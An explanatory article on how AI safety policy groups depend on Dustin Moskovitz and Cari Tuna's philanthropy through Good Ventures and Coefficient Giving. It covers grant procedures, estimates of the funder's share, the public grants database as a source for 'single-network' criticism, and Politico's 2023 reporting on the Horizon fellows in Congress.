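# Dependence on a single philanthropic funder as a political weakness of AI safety groups

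## Who pays for AI policy work, and how a shared funder becomes a political argument

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Much of it is technical research, but it also includes policy work, in which think tanks, university centres and advocacy groups propose rules for AI companies and try to win over legislators and officials. Few of these groups have anything to sell, so they depend on gifts, and for about a decade the largest giver in the field has been one American couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Opponents of AI regulation therefore argue that groups presenting themselves as independent are one billionaire's network. The payments are well documented, but the argument also makes claims about control and motive, which need evidence of their own.

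### The couple, their foundation and its advisers

Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and later the software company Asana. Tuna, a former *Wall Street Journal* reporter, has led the couple's giving since 2011, when they started their foundation, Good Ventures. In late 2025, Forbes India estimated that they had given more than $4 billion, that Moskovitz still held another $11 billion, and that the foundation held roughly $10 billion. The largest share of their giving has gone to global health, including work on malaria and clean water.

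The couple make almost all their grants on the recommendation of Coefficient Giving, a separate organisation in San Francisco that was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell and became independent in June 2017. GiveWell says that Tuna still sits on its board and that its chief executive, Elie Hassenfeld, sits on Coefficient's. Both organisations have roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good, and whose causes include reducing AI risk. The movement's name became a liability after the downfall of Sam Bankman-Fried, a now-jailed cryptocurrency entrepreneur with close ties to it. Tuna told Forbes India that she prefers to "emphasise the ideas over the label".

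The recipients of the money, or grantees, do different kinds of work. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, which Coefficient Giving published in October 2025 under its old name, Open Philanthropy, gives examples of most kinds. Think tanks such as RAND and the Center for a New American Security publish policy research. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University compiles data on semiconductors and AI investment for officials and journalists. Fellowships and training programmes, such as ML Alignment and Theory Scholars (MATS) and BlueDot Impact, prepare people for jobs in research groups, AI companies and government. Evaluators test AI models for dangerous abilities; Open Philanthropy paid for one of their tools, a Stanford test of hacking skill called Cybench. Advocacy groups press for particular laws. Under US tax law, a 501(c)(3) charity faces tight limits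 on lobbying, while a 501(c)(4) group may lobby freely and need not name its donors in public.

### How a grant is made, and who can stop it

Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes five stages. A staff investigator identifies a possible grantee, usually without an application, has a first conversation with them and writes a short case for senior colleagues. If they agree, the investigator spends one to three months on research, which takes around 20 hours of the grantee's time. The investigator's manager and the senior leadership then review a fuller case and decide whether to give "conditional approval". Next, Coefficient formally recommends the grant to a paying body, which does legal checks and makes its own decision. After payment, the investigator checks in periodically, often every six months, and any renewal requires a new investigation. Some senior staff also have small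 budgets for "discretionary" grants, which skip the standard approvals.

Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists several bodies that may pay for grants: the Good Ventures Foundation, a 501(c)(3) charity, a 501(c)(4) action fund, and donor-advised funds. A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity. The donor gives the money away permanently and can then only advise the charity on where to send it, which is why Coefficient Giving speaks of "recommending" grants.

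The paying body formally has the final say, but it almost never refuses a grant that has been conditionally approved. More than 99.5 per cent of these grants have gone through, and in most of the exceptions the grantee asked to cancel or postpone. The important refusals come earlier, when an investigator does not pursue a group or senior staff turn the case down.

The couple's role in approving grants has changed. In Open Philanthropy's first years, Tuna, then its president, and Holden Karnofsky, its executive director, both had to sign off on each grant. By March 2017 a "50/40/10 rule" had loosened this requirement. Tuna and Karnofsky had to understand and support at least half of each programme officer's grantmaking; up to 40 per cent could be grants they could easily imagine supporting if they knew more; and up to 10 per cent could meet neither test. Managers and senior leadership now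 approve grants without a signature from the donors. But Tuna chairs the boards of the two entities that employ most of the staff, and Moskovitz sits on both.

In October 2025 Coefficient Giving, then still called Open Philanthropy, wrote that it sometimes found outstanding opportunities that Good Ventures chose not to pursue, and gave certain conservative AI policy groups as an example. The payment rate is still above 99.5 per cent, presumably because staff know the foundation's limits before they approve anything, and either drop the grants it would refuse or take them to other donors. Counting formal vetoes would therefore miss most of the couple's influence.

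This arrangement also affects what outsiders can see. Coefficient publishes basic information about its grants in a searchable database by default. But a grantee's records may show a payment from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which houses one of the donor-advised funds, and Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* lets grantees decide whether to acknowledge the funder in a published paper. According to the same document, grants from the donor-advised funds count as "public support" when the tax authorities check whether a charity has a broad enough base of support, but grants from the Good Ventures Foundation do not. A charity could in principle pass that check even if nearly all its money originally came from one couple.

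### How large the share is

Nobody publishes a direct figure for Good Ventures' share of philanthropic AI safety money. The available estimates are based on adding up the known grants of known funders.

*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, which drew mainly on public grants databases, estimates that in 2022 Open Philanthropy gave about $73 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (whose main donor is the technology investor Jaan Tallinn) $7 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which pools smaller donations, $5 million. Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund added perhaps $32 million before it collapsed that November. Open Philanthropy gave about 62 per cent of the four funders' total, or 86 per cent without FTX. It also supplied about 40 per cent of the Long-Term Future Fund's money that year.

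The most recent count of AI safety funding is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a grantmaking platform that appears in its own table. As of 1 November 2026, the table listed $409 million from Coefficient for 2025, or 72 per cent of the roughly $566 million from all listed funders. For 2026, Manifund expected $1 billion from Coefficient, or 54 per cent of about $1.85 billion. The 2025 total looks about right, since Open Philanthropy's October 2025 comparison with climate philanthropy implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety in 2024.

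The percentages are softer than they look, and the errors run in both directions:

- Coefficient's public database omits some large AI grants, among them one of $160 million, so the 2025 figure may be too low. The $1 billion for 2026, on the other hand, covers all catastrophic risks and not only AI.
- Some dollars appear twice, because Coefficient funds organisations, such as BlueDot, that make grants themselves.
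- Coefficient's money is not all Good Ventures' money. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* calls the foundation "our main funder", which leaves room for others.
- Moskovitz also gives through other channels. He is paying for $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, and that money sits in the table under the other fund's name.

The couple probably supplied between 60 and 85 per cent of the field's philanthropic money in 2022 and 2025, and will probably supply about half in 2026. These figures cover AI safety as a whole. The couple's share of funding for policy work, where the political argument takes place, could be higher or lower.

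### Funding, control, coordination and interest

Critics and defenders both tend to confuse four different claims. One is that two groups share a funder. A database of payments can settle that, but it doesn't show what either group thinks.

A stronger claim is that the funder controls a group's conclusions, meaning that its money changes what the group says. The formal terms of Coefficient's grants give this claim little support. Coefficient asks for no written reports by default, and where the law requires them for money from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, Coefficient's staff typically never see them. But a funder can influence a group without editing its drafts. A director who must seek renewal in two years from the only donor large enough to keep the staff employed has a reason to avoid a public quarrel. A funder that picks groups whose views it already likes will also end up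 with agreeable grantees without pressing any of them, and from outside this looks much like control.

Groups coordinate with each other when they share drafts, divide up congressional offices, or agree on a common position. Coalitions routinely do this even when their members have entirely different donors, and groups that share a donor may compete with each other and back rival bills.

A separate question is whether the donor stands to gain financially. The couple's foundation gave $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit in 2017, but neither they nor the foundation own a stake in the company. Moskovitz did invest in the AI company Anthropic, as part of its $124 million funding round in 2021. According to Forbes India, the couple moved that stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025 to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest", as Tuna put it, and it was worth an estimated $500 million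 that November. Any large return is to go back into philanthropy. The couple therefore won't profit privately, but they will have more money for their causes if Anthropic's value rises, so a critic can say that they still have an interest, though an unusual one. Coefficient has since gone further with new investments. According to Manifund, it said in a post of 22 October 2026 that by default it and Good Ventures keep no stake in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in, and that the equity goes to the Against Malaria Foundation.

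### The single-network charge, premise by premise

InfluenceWatch, a conservative watchdog's website, describes Coefficient Giving as "part of the grantmaking network of" Moskovitz and Tuna. That description of the funder is hard to dispute. Critics who make the single-network charge also apply the word "network" to the groups it funds, and claim that these groups act as one organisation to advance the funder's aims. The charge has four premises, and its harsher versions add a fifth.

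1. *The groups draw a large part of their income from the same donor.* The grants database supplies half of the evidence. The other half is each group's total budget, since a grant of $1 million means one thing to RAND and another to a start-up with six staff.
2. *The donor wants particular policies.* A general wish to reduce AI risk is too loose to count. The evidence would be the donor's public positions on named bills, its lobbying, or grants tied to a specific measure.
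3. *The money shapes what the groups say.* Grant agreements and correspondence would show it directly. Failing those, one would compare a group's positions before and after it took the money, and look at what happened to grantees who contradicted the funder. If they kept their grants, the premise is in trouble.
4. *The groups act together.* This calls for joint plans, shared drafts or meetings at which they agreed on a line. Overlapping staff and friendships are suggestive, but any small field has them. Open disagreement over the same bill counts against it.
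5. *The donor profits.* One would need to know the donor's holdings, and also show that the policies in question would raise their value. Strict rules might help an established AI company by burdening smaller rivals, or hurt it by slowing its products.

The conclusion that officials should treat a dozen groups as one follows only if the third and fourth premises hold. The first premise supports a weaker conclusion, which defenders often dismiss too quickly. Suppose five institutes publish reports in favour of the same licensing rule. Their agreement is some evidence that the rule is sound if five unrelated donors chose them, but it is weaker evidence if one donor chose all five, because that donor may have picked them for the outlook that led them to support the rule. This is true even if no one put pressure on any author. The foundation can also change its mind and cut all five institutes'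 budgets in the same year.

In politics, the first premise, that the groups share a funder, often persuades people without the other four. Shared funding is public, quick to check and easy to fit into a headline, while evidence of control or coordination is slow to gather and seldom conclusive. The funder, Coefficient Giving, acknowledged in October 2025 that money is "less fungible in policy work" because a group's sources of funds affect its standing. It said that right-of-centre groups benefit from visibly right-of-centre donors, and groups that work on European policy benefit from European ones. Dependence on one donor can therefore reduce a group's influence even where the charge against it is false.

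### Two measures of dependence

The natural measure of a single group's dependence is its largest donor's share of its budget. Many of Coefficient's leading grantees want to keep any one source below half. With such a ceiling, the amount a group can take from its largest donor depends on how much it raises from others. If a group will take no more than a fraction *c* of its budget from Good Ventures, each dollar from elsewhere lets it accept up to *c*/(1 − *c*) dollars from the foundation, which is one dollar when the ceiling is a half and fifty cents when it is a third.

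The number of donors a group has is a poor guide to how much of its funding comes from one source. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, named five principal supporters, including Coefficient, in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, which covered its commitments for 2025. In the same announcement, FAR.AI called itself a growing, independent institution. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI* page reproduces Coefficient's record of a grant of $28,675,000 over three years, dated September 2025. If the announced total includes that grant and is close to $30 million, about 95 per cent of it came from Coefficient.

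For a whole field, a better measure is the sum of the squared shares of all donors, which economists use for market concentration under the name Herfindahl–Hirschman index. With shares *s*₁ to *s*ₙ written as fractions,

*H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ².

A field with one donor scores 1, and a field with *n* equal donors scores 1/*n*. Squaring gives large donors most of the weight, so a crowd of small ones barely moves the result. Dividing 1 by *H* gives the number of equal donors that would produce the same concentration. The figures in this table are invented:

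| Invented field | Donor shares (%) | *H* | Equal donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dominant donor | 60, 15, 10, 10, 5 | 0.405 | 2.5 |
| More even giving | 35, 25, 20, 10, 10 | 0.245 | 4.1 |
| The same, with the top two counted as one | 60, 20, 10, 10 | 0.42 | 2.4 |

Between the first row and the second, the field diversifies by any ordinary standard. The third row has the same money from the same people, but it counts the two largest donors as one, as a critic might if both owed their wealth to the same company. This raises the index to 0.42, slightly above its value in the first row. Counting them as one makes sense if the critic is alleging a financial interest. But two shareholders in one firm may disagree about everything else and fund different groups, and then a critic alleging control should count them as two.

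Manifund's table gives an *H* of about 0.54 for 2025 and 0.33 for expected 2026 amounts. Both figures are rough because the table lists funds, not donors. Longview Philanthropy's row combines many people's money, and Moskovitz's money is spread across more than one row. Little of the drop comes from donors recently won over to the cause. The July 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* said that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had long been in the field. The OpenAI Foundation is the second-largest entry for 2026, at $250 million, and owns a large stake in OpenAI. Its arrival lowers *H* and adds a donor with a direct financial interest in how governments regulate AI.

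## 2014 to 2022: One couple's money and the public grants database

OpenAI received a $30 million grant from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation nine years before OpenAI's own foundation became a large AI safety donor. Open Philanthropy published the terms of that grant and the amounts of most others from the period, so anyone can look them up. Critics have since based much of the single-network charge on those records.

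### Building the field

GiveWell and Good Ventures were already making grants together when they named the effort the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, according to InfluenceWatch. Its early AI grants went mostly to researchers. In 2016 it gave $500,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to keep very capable AI systems safe. It renewed the grant in 2017 with $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) records a grant of $1,995,425 in March 2017 to the institute, a research group at Oxford University.

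The OpenAI grant came in the same month and was fifteen times as large as Oxford's. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), OpenAI would receive $10 million a year for three years. In return, Karnofsky, the funder's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its safety and governance work. Staff wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for more analysis of future policy problems and more research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend). The page also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

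On the same page, Open Philanthropy said it was often hesitant to provide too large a share of an organisation's funding. It was comfortable with its share at OpenAI, which had other large sources of funding, but added that this was "less true of other grantees in this space to date". So by 2017 it already knew that some AI groups depended on it more than it liked.

Funding for policy work started small. Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — Outreach on Technological Risk* records $400,352 in September 2018 for a project that Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, led at the defence think tank CNAS. Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance* lists a grant more than ten times as large, $5,149,398 over three years, awarded in July 2022. The largest policy grants of the period went to Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology,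 which received $55 million ahead of its launch in 2019. In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of what became the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which combines research with advocacy, received $5,160,000 that November, according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)*.

Few of these grants went toward a particular policy. In 2017 Open Philanthropy described much of its AI work as an attempt to build "a general field and culture" that could respond to many possible futures. In practice it paid for institutions, salaries and careers. That makes it hard to tie the money to any one bill, but it also means many people owed their first job in the field to one funder.

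### Why few other donors joined

Open Philanthropy made little effort to find other donors for this work, and it didn't need them at the time. In *Update on Partnerships with External Donors*, Karnofsky (2018) explained that the couple wanted to give away more each year than staff could find good uses for. Staff would mostly have had no unfunded projects to offer a second rich donor. Karnofsky also wanted to improve the organisation's methods before promoting them. He called the surplus temporary and expected to seek more donors once recommended grants exceeded the couple's funds.

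Criminal justice reform was the exception. Its programme officer, Chloe Cockburn, saw far more good projects than her budget could cover, so she sought other donors. Karnofsky estimated that donations made on her advice were worth more than a quarter of what she managed for Open Philanthropy. For farm animal welfare the figure was about a tenth. He gave no figure for AI, which he described as a more "nascent" area, and he thought criminal justice appealed to donors more readily than many of Open Philanthropy's other causes.

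The field's dependence on one couple was therefore partly a choice. Persuading donors to fund work on AI risk was hard in 2018, but Open Philanthropy, the only organisation with the staff and reputation to do it, had decided to wait. Grantees had little reason to try themselves, because winning over five sceptical donors takes months that a new institute can spend on research if its main funder has money to spare. Open Philanthropy dated the "major change in our direction" to 2024, when Good Ventures was nearing the level of spending its founders had in mind.

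### Why the database exists

Open Philanthropy inherited the habit of publishing from GiveWell, whose founders had wondered why large foundations wrote so little about the reasons for their gifts. In an early post on the difficulties of transparency, Open Philanthropy said that drafting public explanations exposed weak points in its thinking. Readers could check any claim, which made the rest more credible, and new donors could learn from someone else's mistakes. Part of the burden fell on grantees, because a page about a grant also describes its recipient. Some drafts took weeks or months of negotiation.

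Nearly every grant had a long write-up until September 2016, when *Update on How We’re Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* (Karnofsky, 2016) announced that most grants would get a basic entry with the date, amount and recipient. Karnofsky had spent more than 70 hours on two blog posts about the case for working on AI risk, and they still gave only an outline.

Karnofsky saw that publishing even this little could do harm. An entry might reveal tactics to political opponents, invite harassment, or need a long explanation to prevent misreading. He named AI as a cause in which the funder risked looking alarmist to some people and obsessed with technology to others. His remedy was to delay the few sensitive entries until there was a good way to explain them. This protects individual sensitive grants but does not stop an opponent from adding up the many harmless ones.

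### What an entry shows and what it leaves out

A typical entry is Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — AI and Security Projects*. It lists the recipient, the focus area, the amount ($116,744), the award date (October 2020) and the grant investigator, Luke Muehlhauser. It describes the purpose in one sentence, as support for work by the CNAS researcher Paul Scharre, and notes that CNAS staff reviewed the page before publication.

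The grant records are easy to collect in bulk. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* listed 2,289 grants in late October 2025 and offered them as a single spreadsheet. DataHub's *Open Philanthropy Grants* republishes Open Philanthropy's list with columns for the grant, organisation, focus area, amount and date. It has no columns for the recipient's total budget, its other donors or the legal body that paid.

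The database has no column showing which entity paid each grant. InfluenceWatch, citing the database, reports that the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, the funder's 501(c)(4) arm, made 322 criminal-justice grants worth $128 million. That is probably wrong, because most of the funder's grants went through a donor-advised fund.

The database omits the couple's investments and political donations. Moskovitz's personal investments, such as his stake in Anthropic, are not grants, and Good Ventures lists its own investments on a separate page. Political donations appear in election filings. InfluenceWatch uses those filings and news reports to show that the couple promised $20 million to Democratic groups in 2016, making them the third-largest donor of that election cycle. It also shows that Moskovitz gave $3 million to MoveOn's political arm and $2 million to the Senate Majority PAC in 2018. These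 donations give critics better evidence for arguing that the couple are partisan than anything in the database does.

Open Philanthropy also left some of its own grants off its website. *Our Process for Publishing Grant Pages* gives three reasons: danger to grantees in countries with hostile governments, grantees' requests for privacy, and contentious political work that opponents could prepare to counter. The website also omitted grants that other donors made on the advice of Open Philanthropy's staff. Karnofsky noted in 2018 that these would appear in the tax returns of the organizations that paid them, but readers would need to know which returns to check.

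### From a spreadsheet to a network map

A reporter or an opponent can turn these entries into a map of influence in about an afternoon, and most of the work is clerical.

1. *Collect the rows.* Filtering by "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" is the obvious start, but it misses grants. In April 2025 FAR.AI had one entry under that label for $2.4 million and another, for $6.65 million, under "Global Catastrophic Risks". Searching by recipient catches both.
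2. *Add up each recipient's rows.* Besides the CNAS grants of 2018, 2020 and 2022, Open Philanthropy gave a planning grant of $24,350, and Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — Risks from Militarized AI* records $101,187 for a working group. The five together come to about $5.8 million, and the 2022 grant is nearly nine-tenths of it.
3. *Attach people.* Staff biographies and board lists connect a recipient to congressional offices, agencies and other recipients.
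4. *Attach companies and families.* Investments, directorships and marriages link the funder to AI companies.
5. *Put the funder in the middle* and give the whole a name.

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) combines all these kinds of link. Some of the personal ties it describes, such as Karnofsky sharing a house with Dario Amodei, had been on Open Philanthropy's own page about OpenAI for six years.

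The first two steps produce solid results as long as the critic gives a date, because entries change. An earlier version of Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance* listed the big CNAS grant at $4,816,710, and an April 2024 update raised it by about $330,000.

A map drawn from one funder's grants will always put that funder at the centre, because each grant links a recipient to the funder and none links recipients to each other. A map of Jaan Tallinn's grants would likewise put him at the centre. The word "network" suggests ties among the grantees, but a list of grants contains no evidence about them. For 20 grantees, it documents 20 links to the funder and none of the 190 possible ties between grantees, each of which would need its own evidence.

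A grant also doesn't prove that the funder and recipient agree. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* explains that the funder made its first grant to MIRI "despite strong reservations" about the institute's research agenda. Politico noted that Scharre, whose work Open Philanthropy funded through a $116,744 grant to CNAS in 2020, had since advocated licences for advanced AI. The database entry for that grant shows that Open Philanthropy wanted his work on AI and security to continue. It doesn't mention licensing, and it can't show whether he would have opposed licensing without the money.

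Old entries also stay in the database after the funding relationship ends. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* lists a second grant to CAIS, of $4,025,729, in April 2023. The next payment, in October 2023, was an "exit grant" meant to cover roughly one year of operations, and Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* gives its size as $1,866,559. Without that third payment, a map would show two large grants within six months, which look like a deepening alliance. Politico's article, also published in October 2023, mentioned only the first grant, from 2022. The three payments do total about $11 million, but a critic who cites them now cannot infer that CAIS still depends on the funder.

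The OpenAI page is different, and it gives the critics a better case than defenders usually allow. Open Philanthropy wrote that it wanted influence, took a board seat to get it and listed what its director would argue for. The grant counts against the claim that the funder only wrote cheques and stayed out of grantees' affairs. It is weak evidence about the think tanks, though, because Open Philanthropy described the grant's structure as unusual on the same page.

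### Open donors and closed ones

American tax law would have let the couple disclose much less. Nonprofits file public annual returns, but how much a return reveals about a donor depends on the route the money takes.

| Route | What the public returns show | What stays out of them |
|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | Each grant and its recipient, and who funds the foundation | Most of the reasons for a grant |
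| Donor-advised fund | The grants of the charity that houses the fund | Whose account paid for each grant |
| 501(c)(4) group | The grants the group makes | The names of its donors |

Open Philanthropy's *Governance* shows that the funder used all three. A think tank might therefore have named only the Silicon Valley Community Foundation in its own accounts. Open Philanthropy chose to reveal the source of the money by publishing the database.

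Critics could use even Open Philanthropy's explanation of this arrangement. LittleSis, a website that maps ties among powerful people and institutions, has an entry titled *Open Philanthropy Project and Silicon Valley Community Foundation have/had a hierarchical relationship*. The entry cites as evidence a paragraph in which Open Philanthropy described its donor-advised fund and said that most of the money in it came from the couple.

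A map of funding made from public records tends to overstate the weight of donors who disclose their grants. If a second billionaire had given the same sums to groups on the other side of the AI debate through a donor-advised fund and a 501(c)(4), and had published nothing, a critic would have found only scattered payments from a community foundation and an advocacy group with unnamed backers. There would have been no file to download and no donor to name. This doesn't make the couple's share of AI safety money small, but it skews comparisons between their "network" and anyone else's.

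### Thinner entries after 2023

Coefficient Giving publishes less about each grant than Open Philanthropy did, though the decline began in 2016, long before Washington reporters took an interest. In 2023 Open Philanthropy stopped naming most individual recipients, and it removed some names from older pages. In mid-2025 it stopped writing the short summaries it had produced for most grants since 2012. Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants* now promises "the vast majority" of grants, where the earlier policy said "almost all". Each fund now has its own database, so a group that draws on two funds may appear in two lists.

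It is harder to tell whether publication has also become slower. Coefficient says entries typically appear within a few months. This roughly matches Good Ventures' list in late October 2025, when the newest grants dated from May, about five months earlier. But Open Philanthropy had already mentioned backlogs and grantees' requests to delay publication in its earlier policy, and nobody seems to have measured the delay before and after 2023.

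The gaps also make the totals uncertain. Manifund, whose tally relies on the public entries, said in July 2026 that it did not know the sum of the non-public AI safety grants. Coefficient has a fair reason for withholding some of these, since publicity can hurt a grantee in a sensitive political setting. Critics can reply that the public has most reason to know about policy grants. Each omission also weakens the best answer to the charge of secrecy, that the funder publishes its records voluntarily.

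### Criminal-justice grants as ammunition

The database covers every cause the couple support, so an attack can begin far from AI. In February 2026 Fox News, a conservative broadcaster, reported that Coefficient Giving had spent years "quietly funding" groups that wanted to defund the police or abolish the immigration agency ICE. The report never mentioned AI. It listed grants from 2016 to 2021, when Open Philanthropy still had a criminal-justice programme:

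| Recipient | Total |
|---|---|
| Alliance for Safety and Justice | $11,750,000 |
| JustLeadershipUSA | $4,440,000 |
| Color of Change and affiliates | $3,259,100 |
| Fair and Just Prosecution | $3,000,000 |
| People's Action | $1,927,640 |
| National Bail Fund Network | $404,800 |
| Free Migration Project | $24,000 |

Fox gave no source for these sums, but many of them are as exact as database entries. Its total for the whole programme, $130 million, is also close to the $128 million that InfluenceWatch had taken from the database in 2020. If the figures did come from there, "quietly" seems the wrong word, because the funder had posted the grants on its own website.

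The seven groups received about $24.8 million, or 19 per cent of the programme's total. Fox paired their grants with the groups' most provocative statements, regardless of when they were made. It quoted a January 2026 People's Action press release on defunding ICE, and a Free Migration Project post written after an ICE agent killed a Minnesota activist that year. Open Philanthropy had stopped making such grants in 2021, and its total support for the Free Migration Project was too small to pay one employee for a year.

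A spokesperson for Coefficient replied that the grants had supported projects "to improve public safety, reduce government spending, and keep families together". The spokesperson noted that one recipient was the American Conservative Union, which hosts the CPAC conference, and that President Trump signed the First Step Act, a bipartisan reform, in 2018, while Open Philanthropy was funding this work.

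The reply is accurate but weak. The American Conservative Union received $612,000, less than half of one per cent of the programme. Mentioning a law that passed while the grants were being made implies that they deserve credit for it without showing that they do, much as Fox implied blame. The clean break in 2021 also needs qualifying, because Open Philanthropy then gave the programme's successor, Just Impact, $50 million over three and a half years. The reply does not refute Fox's main factual claim, that most of the money went to progressive groups.

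The report also left out other donors. Open Philanthropy had attracted more outside money for criminal justice than for any other cause, but it had kept the outside donors' grants off its website. A critic using the database would find only the couple's share and could blame only them.

An AI think tank with the same funder suffers by association. A Republican congressional aide who looks up the think tank's largest donor can find the police and immigration grants within minutes. The think tank had no part in those grants, and changing its own research will not remove the association. It can publish its full list of donors and reduce the share of its funding that comes from this one, but before 2023 few donors were available to replace it.

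## 2023: The Politico report on Open Philanthropy and the Horizon fellows

In the autumn of 2023, the Senate was working out how to regulate AI. Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's three chief lieutenants on the legislation each had a fellow in their office whose salary Open Philanthropy funded. Brendan Bordelon reported this in Politico on 13 October, in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, and critics were still repeating the article's quotations two years later.

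### What Politico documented

The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains people with technical backgrounds and pays for them to spend a year or two in government offices or think tanks. Bordelon wrote that Open Philanthropy "effectively created" Horizon in 2022, and he counted more than a dozen AI fellows it funded. Some worked at the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and others at think tanks such as RAND. He also asked the congressional offices what their fellows did.

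| Office | Fellow | What the office told Politico |
|---|---|---|
| Sen. Martin Heinrich (Democrat) | AI | The senator decides policy, and senior aides supervise the fellow |
| Sen. Mike Rounds (Republican) | AI | No response |
| Sen. Todd Young (Republican) | Biosecurity | The fellow has "limited involvement" in AI policy |
| Sen. Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | AI, straight from a job at OpenAI | Would not say whether the fellow was working on his AI licensing plan |
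| House Science Committee | AI | The fellow works under policy staff on the committee's priorities |
| Senate Commerce Committee | AI, since hired full time | The fellow worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act |

Bordelon inferred from thin evidence that Horizon fellows "appear to be taking direct roles in writing AI bills". He cited a line about "drafting legislation" on Open Philanthropy's website, but *Technology Policy Fellowship*, the page it came from, lists this with research and hearing preparation as general examples of what congressional fellows do. He also had photographs of the Rounds and Heinrich fellows at a closed Senate forum on AI. Some fellows may well have drafted parts of bills, since drafting was part of the job description, but the article doesn't identify a bill or clause that any of them wrote. The headline's claim of a takeover also overstated the significance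 of six placements in a Congress with thousands of staff, though few offices mattered more to AI law that autumn than the ones where the fellows worked.

Politico reported "nearly $3 million" in funding for the first group of fellows. Open Philanthropy (2022) listed the exact sum, $2,869,940, in its grants database, along with the name and host of each of the 15 fellows. Ten went to think tanks, three to federal agencies and two to the Senate, and a third of the group worked on biosecurity. The sum comes to about $191,000 a fellow, but it also covered the cost of running the programme and grants to some of the hosts.

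### Who pays a fellow and who directs the work

Fellows train part-time for about ten weeks, then talk to possible hosts until they and an office choose each other. Horizon's co-founder and executive director, Remco Zwetsloot, described the terms in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Most fellows received $105,000 a year and a health-insurance stipend, and junior fellows received $70,000. Horizon kept pay well below what technology companies offer because it wanted people who would later accept a government salary.

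According to Politico, the arrangement is legal under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets nonprofits cover the salaries of fellows who work on Capitol Hill or in the federal government. The office supervises the fellow and sets the work, and it gets a full-time specialist without spending its own staff budget. A funder can influence who is available for offices to choose from, but it cannot give the fellow orders.

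Supporters and critics told Bordelon that the programme had grown because Washington had so few staff who understood the technology. Zwetsloot said that in an ideal world government offices would employ such experts permanently, partly so that corporate lobbyists could not overpower them, and that he hoped programmes like his would become unnecessary. He and Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, pointed to TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which also place fellows in Congress.

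### Conflict of interest and disclosure

Tim Stretton, who runs a congressional oversight programme at the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that the Horizon placements were "a conflict of interest." He said congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has specific policy interests, or draft laws or brief lawmakers on matters from which their backers could conceivably gain.

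Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that Horizon did not direct fellows to particular offices. Levine denied that money motivated the funder, its donors or its grantees.

Stretton's objection about policy interests clearly applies to Open Philanthropy, which said on its fellowship page that it was helping people into policy work because the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology were one of its top priorities. But the same objection would rule out many older programmes. In its 2021 call for applicants, Open Philanthropy compared its fellowship to a health policy fellowship from the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a large health charity. That foundation presumably has views on the subject too, and few people would bar its fellows from working on health policy.

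His objection about gain depends on the funder's ties to AI companies, and Politico found several. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's company Asana in 2016, and Adam D'Angelo sat on the boards of both OpenAI and Asana. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants, held one of the four seats on Anthropic's board.

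Bordelon missed a detail that would have strengthened Stretton's case. In a question-and-answer session for applicants in August 2021, Open Philanthropy named Muehlhauser as the programme officer responsible for the fellowship. By October 2023, he was a director of Anthropic, a company that the fellows' offices might regulate. Levine told Politico that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. This answers a charge of personal enrichment, but a director has duties to a company even if he owns none of it.

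Even so, Stretton went too far when he said that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". A philanthropy paid the fellows, and Politico offered no evidence that a company had chosen or instructed any of them. Blumenthal's fellow did come from OpenAI, and a 2022 fellow in Heinrich's office came from the chipmaker Nvidia. But Zwetsloot, who had spent a few months as a contractor at OpenAI, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that some people who leave the big AI companies become quite critical of them.

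David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, said that paying fellows through Horizon suggested an attempt to mask their ties to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or AI companies. He asked readers to imagine the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC using a supposedly separate foundation to fund foreign policy experts in congressional offices.

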